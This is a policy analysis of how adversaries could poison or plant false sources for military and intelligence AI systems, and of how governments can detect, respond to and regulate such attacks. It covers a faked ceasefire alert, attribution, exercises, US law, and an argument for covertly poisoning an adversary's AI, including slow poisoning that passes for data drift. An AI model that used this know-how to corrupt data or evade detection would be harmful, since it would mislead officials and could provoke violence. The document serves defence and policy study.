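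The liaison officer calls a monitor on a number from the mission's own directory, because an attacker who can fake a video can also fake a voice. The officer asks what the monitor can see on the road without mentioning the alert, because a leading question can prompt the expected answer. A monitor who has already read the alert is a less useful witness. The monitor reports that the road is empty, but there is a second road that nobody can see.

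On the hotline, the other side denies any crossing, as a guilty government also would. But the other side's officer adds that the guns were leaving under the agreement's timetable and invites the monitors to count them, so the monitors can check that claim.

By 7.30 the officials know that the guns moved on the permitted side of the line and that no witness has seen a crossing, but they cannot yet explain the video. They should record the alert as unsupported rather than disproved, because nobody has looked at the second road.

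### When to wait

Officials can compare the expected harm of acting at once with the expected harm of waiting for a check. Suppose acting on a false report does 100 units of harm, because it destroys a ceasefire that was holding, and responding late to a true report does 10. If *p* is the chance that the report is false, the expected harm is 100 × *p* from acting at once and 10 × (1 − *p*) from waiting. Waiting is better when *p* is greater than 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent.

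At 7.30 the chance that the report is false is far above the rule's threshold. At 6.10, when everything on the screen agreed, an official might have put it at 5 per cent, and the rule would have favoured sending troops. A convincing fake therefore distorts the estimate the rule depends on. Officials should base that estimate on how many separate origins the report has. Until someone has counted them, officials should rarely be more than 91 per cent confident in an alert from a single AI system.

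The rule also assumes that the check will expose any false report. If it would expose only half of them, waiting is better only when the chance that the report is false exceeds about 17 per cent. If it would expose one in ten, the threshold is 50 per cent. Waiting for confirmation from a feed that carries the same planted material mostly wastes time. The threshold also rises when a slow check increases the harm from waiting. If waiting for a satellite to pass over would do harm of 40 instead of 10, the threshold would be 29 per cent, even if the check exposed every false report.

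Officials can often take a precaution that does little harm while they wait. Suppose that moving troops into shelter does 3 units of harm if the report is false, and reduces the harm from delay from 10 units to 4 if it is true. Sheltering and waiting is then better than acting at once whenever the chance that the report is false exceeds about 4 per cent. But the precaution has to look defensive to the other side, or it could itself start the fighting.

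An adversary who knows that officials follow this rule can exploit it by making true warnings look false. Suppose officials receive 20 reports of violations, 19 of them true. Each report has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so they act on all 20 and lose 100 from the one mistake. The adversary then plants two more false reports that look like the others. Now 3 of 22 are false, or about 14 per cent, so the officials wait every time. They lose 190 because they respond late to 19 real violations, but waiting is still better than acting on all 22, which would lose them 300. The two fakes have nearly doubled the officials' losses and given the adversary a head start on every real violation.

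Attaching an obvious fake to a real event could have the same effect. The fake satellite image of the US radar in Qatar, which really was damaged, could have worked this way.

No choice of threshold removes this weakness, but faster checks reduce it. If a telephone call to a monitor cut the harm from each delay from 10 units to 2.5, checking the 19 true reports would cause 47.5 units of harm, not counting staff time, regardless of how many fakes the adversary added. Officials should also decide beforehand how long they will wait, keep that limit secret, and act on the evidence they have when the time is up. Otherwise an attacker can prolong the delay by supplying new reasons for doubt.

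### Malfunction, mistake or attack

UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, separates safety risks, which come from an AI system's own weaknesses, from security risks, which come from deliberate attacks. In a crisis, officials see a confident but wrong statement in either case. The old map in the ceasefire case was an honest mistake. The video might come from a hostile state or from someone who wanted clicks. If the system had also named a regiment that doesn't exist, that would probably have been a hallucination. The causes can also combine. For example, a planted article about a crossing is more believable when an outdated map puts guns on the wrong side of the line.

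Software can distort information that was accurate when it arrived. The 2023 workshop proceedings warn that a model summarising surveillance data can add details that the data did not contain, and that these may affect a military response. People working under time pressure find such errors hard to detect.

Staff can narrow down the cause by repeating the question on a sealed copy of the system, leaving out one document at a time. If the system reports a crossing in 18 of 20 runs with a particular news article and in one of 20 without it, the article almost certainly produced the conclusion. The test can't show whether the article's writer lied, made a mistake or copied someone else.

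Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, takes much longer. Investigators have to find out who published the item, who controls that person or company, and who gave the order or paid. Each answer may depend on records in another country. Bergman proved that the warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 were false without finding out who had made them.

AI could make attribution harder or easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers who use similar AI tools are difficult to tell apart, that AI may make it easier to disguise an attack as someone else's, and that human operators leave fewer clues when software does more of the work. But AI may also help investigators combine scattered evidence quickly, and an attacker who uses a distinctive AI system might be recognisable by it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a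 future in which confident attribution becomes impossible, partly because AI-made disinformation hides the culprit. Attribution is already too slow for decisions that must be made within hours, so planners don't need to decide which forecast is right.

Officials can decide whether to send troops without knowing who made the video. They need to know whether anyone crossed the line, which a monitor may be able to tell them within the hour. Identifying the video's maker matters only if they want to punish someone, and that can wait for weeks. Separating the two decisions also protects them if the video came from a third party, such as a militia that opposes the peace and wants each government to blame the other.

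The damage an attack causes is a poor guide to what the attacker intended. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that a military may poison an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system, yet cause economic losses, harm to civilians or escalation. A government that judged the attacker's intent by the damage could retaliate for harm the attacker had not planned.

Investigators can answer these questions later only if staff preserve the evidence before they clean the system:

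- every document, image and message that the system retrieved, including those it did not cite, with the time of retrieval and a hash;
- the question, the operator's standing instructions and the exact version of the model;
- the agents' tool logs, saved memory and messages to one another;
- the raw sensor readings;
- the report as it went out, and the names of everyone who received it.

An administrator who deletes a false article from the document store also deletes the best evidence of the attack. The administrator should therefore copy the article to a sealed archive before deleting it, which takes a few minutes.

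### Suspending sources and working without the system

The quickest response is to suspend the suspected source, so that the system stops retrieving from it. In the ceasefire case, the watch officer could block the regional news site and tell the system to ignore notes and summaries based on it. But an attacker may want the agency to overreact, and could plant one false item in the monitors' reporting channel to provoke officials into cutting off the monitors, their best witnesses. It is therefore safer to suspend as little as possible, such as one account or one night's articles, and to let people keep reading the suspended material.

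Staff can also restore the document store and the agents' memory from a snapshot taken before the attack. This removes false material they haven't found yet, along with everything true that arrived in the same period. The restored copy is still useful for background questions, such as where the line runs, and staff can add newer reports by hand as they check them. The snapshot won't help if the attacker planted the material before it was taken, so staff should repeat the question that raised suspicion on the restored copy before relying on it.

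If nobody can tell how far the damage extends, staff may have to work without the system, and they can't match its scale. Twenty analysts who each read 300 pages a day would cover 0.1 per cent of Maven's 6 million. They can manage only if someone has decided in advance which few questions matter most in a crisis and which people and instruments can answer them. Those people's telephone numbers should be kept on paper. Staff also need to practise working without the system, because people who have let software do a task for years may no longer do it well.

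As soon as officials seriously doubt the report, they should warn the allies who received it, without waiting for proof. If an ally has already quoted the report in one of its own, the claim may come back to Washington looking like independent confirmation. In the warning, officials should identify the report exactly, specify which parts are in doubt, and ask recipients not to act on it or pass it on. They can do this without revealing how they found the problem.

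Sending the warning directly to every recipient probably works better than posting a correction for them to find. Direct warnings worked better with the AI agents that Yu and colleagues tested. Human staff may respond differently, but many of the recipients will have AI systems that have already stored the report. Officials might also tell the other party to the ceasefire, which could otherwise mistake troops moving into shelter for troops preparing to attack.

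### The wider risks to stability

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe published for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, examines how attacks on AI in military systems or critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

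RAND Europe analysed five scenarios and found that a weakness, or even the belief that one exists, could damage the credibility of UK defence with adversaries and allies. An ally who learned that London had nearly sent troops because of a fake video might hesitate to act on its next warning, even if that warning was true. RAND also found that the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction, and of identifying the attacker, can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Non-state actors add to the confusion as the technology becomes easier to obtain. A government that assumes only a state could have faked the ceasefire violation might retaliate against the wrong party.

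The most serious finding is that an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could accidentally disrupt nuclear command if the two share communications. The victim might then fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

AI would be poor at judging whether fear of a nuclear first strike was justified. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that systems meant to warn of such a strike may fail in a crisis, when leaders need them most. No real data exists on what reliably precedes a first strike, so a trained model could at best report unusual behaviour. The paper cites a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported approaching American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. No attacker had caused the false alarm.

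RAND Europe concluded that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence towards the attacker. This is less certain because Zhang and colleagues at RAND have doubts about attacks designed to hide objects from AI, which require a lot of knowledge of the target. Planting a document usually requires less knowledge, so whether the attacker gains an advantage probably depends on the kind of attack. Scenarios can show how an attack might lead to war, but not how likely that is.

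Kunertova (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study that the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. She found that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The vulnerabilities differ in their consequences, which grow as commanders come to depend on the systems. She drew on published sources, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington, and scenarios.

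The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both find that officials will struggle to distinguish interference from system failure and both recommend preparing alternatives to the main system. Kunertova also recommends vetting the data that enters a model and separating its training periods from its operational use, so that staff can isolate poisoned data. Her comparison with cyber risks fits stolen models and altered databases well, but it fits a planted news article less well because planting one doesn't require a break-in. Planted articles are closer to ordinary wartime deception, which is even older than cyber risks, so her broader point still holds.

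The experts she consulted named four likely actions against military AI: blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers. They thought people were the most vulnerable component, ahead of data and algorithms. For a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, they tended to prefer diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses. They concluded that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether AI was involved. This is only partly reassuring for source attacks, because the attacker in the ceasefire case is fabricating exactly those details.

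She urges NATO to decide in advance what would trigger a response and to authorise commanders to act on it, so that short deadlines do not paralyse decisions. But if the trigger were an AI system's report of a crossing, a commander could order a response before anyone had telephoned a monitor. The trigger should include confirmation from at least one channel that gets no information from the AI system.

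### What table-top exercises showed

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members and talked through an imagined crisis as it unfolded. The scenario had criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable rival model appeared that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

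Participants had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account, which might be biased. The same problem would arise after a source attack, because the supplier of the AI system may hold the logs and have a commercial reason to blame the data. The government in the exercise also had a reason to hesitate, because acting against a company it had publicly supported meant admitting a failure. Officials who have promoted an AI system might be slow to admit that an attacker had manipulated its output.

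In the cyberattack exercises reported by Shamir and colleagues, participants disagreed about how widely to share intelligence, with options ranging from a small group of trusted allies to a wide audience that included potential adversaries. They found it more useful to give specific, practical information to those most exposed than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. This supports sending a precise recall notice to everyone who received a false report. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Because the exercises were about cyberattacks, they don't show whether senior officials would recognise a false report.

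More than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society representatives met in Washington on 10 April 2025 for a larger scenario exercise on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), which describes the exercise, sets out one future in which states permit AI for logistics and readiness but not for targeting. In another, they build AI into nuclear command without having agreed on any controls or safety standards. A government that received a doubtful warning in this second future would also have to wonder what the other side's AI was reporting.

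Kunertova recommends exercises with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without losing speed. The ceasefire scenario would suit such an exercise. The organisers could give two groups the same opening alert, the same telephone numbers and one hour, but make the violation real for only one group. If the alert were fake in every exercise, officials would learn to wait every time, which would help an adversary planning a real attack.

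## Dividing responsibility and settling law and policy

Suppose a smuggler publishes a false page about who owns the *Calder Bay*, and the naval agent repeats the claim in a report. The claim reaches a commander even though four organisations have all done their usual jobs. The national cyber agency protects networks, but the smuggler didn't break into one. The counter-disinformation office monitors public debate, and the page had only nine visitors. The intelligence agency vets its informants, but its officers didn't recruit this source. The company that made the model chose its training data long before the page existed.

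### Who could own each task

| Task | Possible owner | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the source inventory and check each input | The office that runs the system | It wants people to use the system, so it may play down problems |
| Spot sites and accounts aimed at AI systems | The counter-disinformation office | Its staff are used to measuring human audiences |
| Judge who is behind a source and whether reports share an origin | The intelligence agency's open-source staff | They work for analysts, and agents read far more than analysts do |
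| Set minimum security rules and collect reports of attacks | The national cyber agency | It may regard a lie on a public page as none of its business |
| Account for the training data | The developer, under contract | Trade secrets, and data that nobody has read |
| Test the system together with its sources and staff | An office that neither built nor bought it | It needs access to classified stores |
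| Suspend a source or withdraw a report | A watch officer named in advance | Fear of cutting off a true warning |

The office that runs the system is best placed to take on any responsibility the table leaves out, because it can see most of what reaches the model. It shouldn't also judge whether the system is safe enough, because it would be assessing its own work.

Contracts matter more here than in most areas of defence because private firms supply so much of the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Military feeds probably shaped that list far more than Claude's training data did, but no defence official chose the training data. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird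 AI Provisions* adds that licensing Maven from Palantir gives the army less reason to build the knowledge it needs to understand the risks.

### What the rules require

The most detailed public text, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is only advisory. The NSA issued it jointly with the FBI, the US civilian cyber agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends recording where data came from, signing every revision, and asking suppliers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. A supplier that never checked its data could honestly give this certification, because it covers only known compromises.

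Some of the advice would also fail against the attacks described earlier. For data crawled from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. This would stop someone with one website, but not the Pravda network, which has more than a hundred domains and subdomains. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference.

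Binding rules for the US military come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress enacted the 2026 version on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI that covers prompt injection, model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its own practices, including the use of unauthorised AI software. The report could reveal tools missing from source inventories, but the section doesn't require the department to publish it or the policy.

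The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI that the Defense Department buys, covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the term appears only in 1513.) According to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework will reach contractors through the department's procurement rules and its certification scheme. Until the department changes those rules, contractors have no new duties under the section. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework itself. It also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so officials could lawfully settle for modest requirements.

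Section 1513 covers some source attacks better than others. It defines the technology it covers as including a model's code, its weights and the data used to develop it, but doesn't mention documents that a finished system fetches. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could include them. If it doesn't, a contractor might comply fully and still supply an agent that treats the page about the *Calder Bay* as true.

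The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, is a presidential order, so it binds the agencies. A later president can cancel it, as this president cancelled a Biden administration memo. The memorandum gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA until 3 October to write a joint strategy with minimum security practices for AI. Defence and intelligence officials had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

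The memo also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could deliver a model trained on poisoned data and still meet that condition, as long as nobody modified the model afterward. The memo defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks, but the public text does not assign that work to anyone. A classified annex may do so. Agencies must also start sharing data and models for common tasks, which saves effort but could spread one poisoned dataset to several agencies.

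The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would add a duty to report attacks. Suppliers of frontier models that the defence secretary designates would have 72 hours to report any poisoning they discovered in training data or in "retrieval corpora", the collections a system searches. The department would then have seven days to notify Congress. Unlike section 1513, the bill mentions retrieval explicitly, but it is only a proposal. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a supplier that doesn't look for poisoning will also have little to report.

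Policy outside the United States is mostly looser. Kunertova says NATO's 2024 AI strategy encourages allies to study future threats and reach a reasonable level of readiness. It is a political commitment, and each ally decides how to carry it out. The UK's cyber agency helped write the 2025 guidance, which is advisory there too. However, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI binds the ministry's staff.

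The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect, require measures against the poisoning of training data where appropriate. However, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry may still benefit, because the Act obliges companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. A planner could use the summary to fill in part of an entry marked "unknown" in the source inventory.

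### Three proposals

In a CEPA article, Jan and Perdue call on governments to treat verification systems as critical infrastructure and take them even more seriously than banks, elections and power grids. They don't specify which systems they mean or what this would cost. In the United States, the label mainly brings advice, threat warnings and help from a federal agency, and classified systems already follow stricter rules. The label would therefore help private suppliers most, such as ship-tracking and satellite companies. But if it came with expensive duties, small suppliers might stop selling to governments, leaving fewer independent feeds to compare.

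They also want developers to train systems not to treat repetition as confirmation. This is cheaper, and a developer could test whether the training worked by comparing a model's confidence in copied reports with its confidence in separate observations.

The Pentagon funds ways to detect AI-made media, including a research programme called Semantic Forensics and a contract with the company Hive. But Ginsberg argues in Breaking Defense that it neglects the training data of the models its analysts rely on. He is right that a deepfake detector can't show whether a model is slanted. His evidence of neglect is weaker, because he gives no budget figures and Congress had already ordered protection against data poisoning. He also says the UK AI Security Institute found hostile content in real training data, but its researchers had planted the documents themselves.

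Ginsberg proposes that where accuracy matters, nobody should trust a model whose training data they can't verify. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every leading commercial model, including those on GenAI.mil. An agency could more easily follow the weaker rule suggested earlier, which requires a document for any fact that affects a decision. Ginsberg also wants testers to check whether hostile training data has already influenced a model, which is feasible for a limited list of subjects. The training he recommends for defence staff on poisoning would be inexpensive, and the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) already gives the department a year to add AI to its cybersecurity training.

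Hershkovitz's study for INSS assumes that some poisoning will happen. It advises agencies to plan for working under uncertainty, which means knowing how much to trust a piece of data and what to do when they can no longer trust it. An agency could start immediately without any supplier's permission, and would mainly need staff time for exercises and for maintaining a second way of working. The training should mix true reports with false ones, as crisis exercises do.

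The study also recommends that governments treat public datasets and model repositories as part of the national security attack surface. That could become very expensive. At one minute per page, checking the 2 billion pages in a single monthly Common Crawl would take about 20,000 people a full year. Many citizens would also object to security officials supervising Wikipedia. Governments could more realistically pay for signed, dated copies of a few important datasets and leave the editing to others.

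### The case for fixing ordinary errors first

The publicly known harm supports paying to reduce ordinary errors before paying to defend against attacks, since nobody has linked the Minab strike or the near-boarding of the Chinese ship to an attacker. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

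Whether an agency should spend money on reducing ordinary errors or on stopping attacks depends on how many false answers each would prevent and how much harm those answers would do. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 AI-assisted answers a month, and 4 per cent of them contain ordinary errors. Adversaries attack another 200 answers and succeed with 30 per cent. Halving the ordinary errors would prevent 200 false answers, while stopping every attack would prevent 60. At equal cost, stopping the attacks is better only if a planted falsehood does more than 3.3 times as much harm as an ordinary one, which it might, because the attacker chooses its subject and timing.

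Many safeguards would catch some honest mistakes as well as some attacks, including current dates on records, links between databases, labels on AI-written text and time to trace decisive claims. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a similar case, and its recommendations include research to make these systems more reliable and secure, and better training for the people who use them. Digital signatures and repeated tests by a hostile team help much less with ordinary errors. A planner with a small budget should therefore pay first for the measures that address both, and reserve hostile-team tests for systems that could lead to the use of force.

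### Whether to poison an adversary's AI

Governments could carry out source attacks themselves. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that American law permits covert poisoning of an adversary's military AI. He relies on Title 50, the part of US law on war and national defence, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US role becoming apparent. The president must approve each operation in a document called a finding, and Congress must be told.

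Conti argues that corrupting a reconnaissance or targeting model fits this definition, even in peacetime. An intelligence agency would lead and the Defense Department would help, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He doesn't think the laws of war bind such work outside an armed conflict, but would still use their principles as a guide. The operation should affect only military systems, avoid excessive harm to civilians and bring a definite military advantage. He claims that poisoning takes few resources and that the adversary would need far more to detect and repair it. Even a suspicion of poisoning could make commanders abandon their AI and go back to slower methods.

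The argument about domestic law is plausible, because the definition is broad. But a president's approval settles only whether an operation is lawful under US law, and the operation could still violate international law. The statute also forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion, policies or media. Corrupting a dataset inside a foreign army's laboratory would not raise that problem, but spreading false material across the public web might, because American readers and chatbots would also take it in. A government lawyer could reply that nobody intended them to.

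The wisdom of the policy is more doubtful than its legality, largely because so much data is shared. Homeland Security Newswire notes that militaries have an incentive to mix their own data with commercial and open-source material, because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. ExecutiveGov says that the commercial models the Pentagon uses learn partly from public data. Poisoned data planted there to corrupt a Chinese model could end up in an American or allied one.

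Corrupting DeepSeek's freely downloadable models to reach a Chinese military version would also affect the companies and hospitals that use them. Conti proposes a trigger that works only in clearly defined military situations, but rare triggers seldom worked in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. An army may also keep using an AI system it knows is faulty. Conti accepts that civilians might die as a result and that the adversary might blame Washington. He recommends careful targeting and a prepared publicity campaign, but the campaign would not protect civilians.

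Adversaries could also copy the method. Conti himself considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He recommends slow poisoning because small distortions that accumulate are harder to detect. Yet the NSA and its partners tell operators in their 2025 guidance that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from data drift, an ordinary shift in the input over time, than from an attack. Both documents are public, so a foreign service can learn which kind of attack American operators are most likely to mistake for drift. RAND Europe's warning about accidentally disrupting nuclear command also applies to American attacks.

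The attacker may also be unable to tell whether the operation worked. It can rarely test a classified foreign model, and an adversary who found the poisoned data could quietly repair the model and let Washington keep relying on a weakness that no longer existed. The objections are weakest for a closed military system that an agency can reach directly during a war. They seem decisive against poisoning public data in peacetime, because the attacker can neither limit the harm nor measure the benefit.

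### Deterrence and agreed limits

Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker expects a response, which is unlikely when attribution is weak. Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and success is worth 40 units to the attacker, giving an expected value of 20. If the punishment would be a loss of 50 units, deterring the attack requires the attacker to expect at least a 40 per cent chance of being caught and punished. If the real chance is 10 per cent, the punishment would have to take away 200 units, five times what the attacker hoped to gain. Threats that far out of proportion are hard to believe, and carrying one out against the wrong country would be a disaster.

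Better defences reduce the need for attribution. If they cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 5 per cent, its expected value falls to 2 units, and a 4 per cent chance of the original punishment is enough to deter it. Some attackers will keep trying because publishing a page costs almost nothing, but each attempt will achieve less.

Kunertova suggests that NATO deter attacks through ambiguity, by showing that it can recover while hiding how its sensitive AI works. An adversary would then find it harder to rehearse an attack. This approach works less well for commercial models, which the adversary can rent. Secrecy can also hide faults from a government's own inspectors, and Kunertova warns that it must not weaken accountability within NATO.

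A general ban on source attacks would be almost impossible to verify, because a false web page looks the same whether a government, a contractor or a fraudster wrote it. It would also cover deception that armies have always used in war. Narrower limits are more likely to work. Governments could promise not to corrupt the data behind nuclear warning systems, the reports of ceasefire monitors or the position signals that keep ships from colliding. Both sides would suffer if any of these failed, so each has a reason to keep the promise even when it can't check whether the other does.

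One precedent is a voluntary norm, agreed by a UN group of experts in 2015, that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. Calling verification systems critical infrastructure, as Jan and Perdue propose, might bring a civilian ship-tracking service under that norm, but it would do little for a military targeting system. The norm also has no means of enforcement. Breaking it mainly damages a state's reputation, and only if someone can show who was responsible.

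Governments can agree more easily on what to do after an incident. They could promise to answer urgent questions about a suspicious report, let neutral monitors look into it, and share copies of the false material. None of this requires anyone to admit guilt or prove who carried out the attack, and these steps would help just as much if the report turned out to be an honest mistake.
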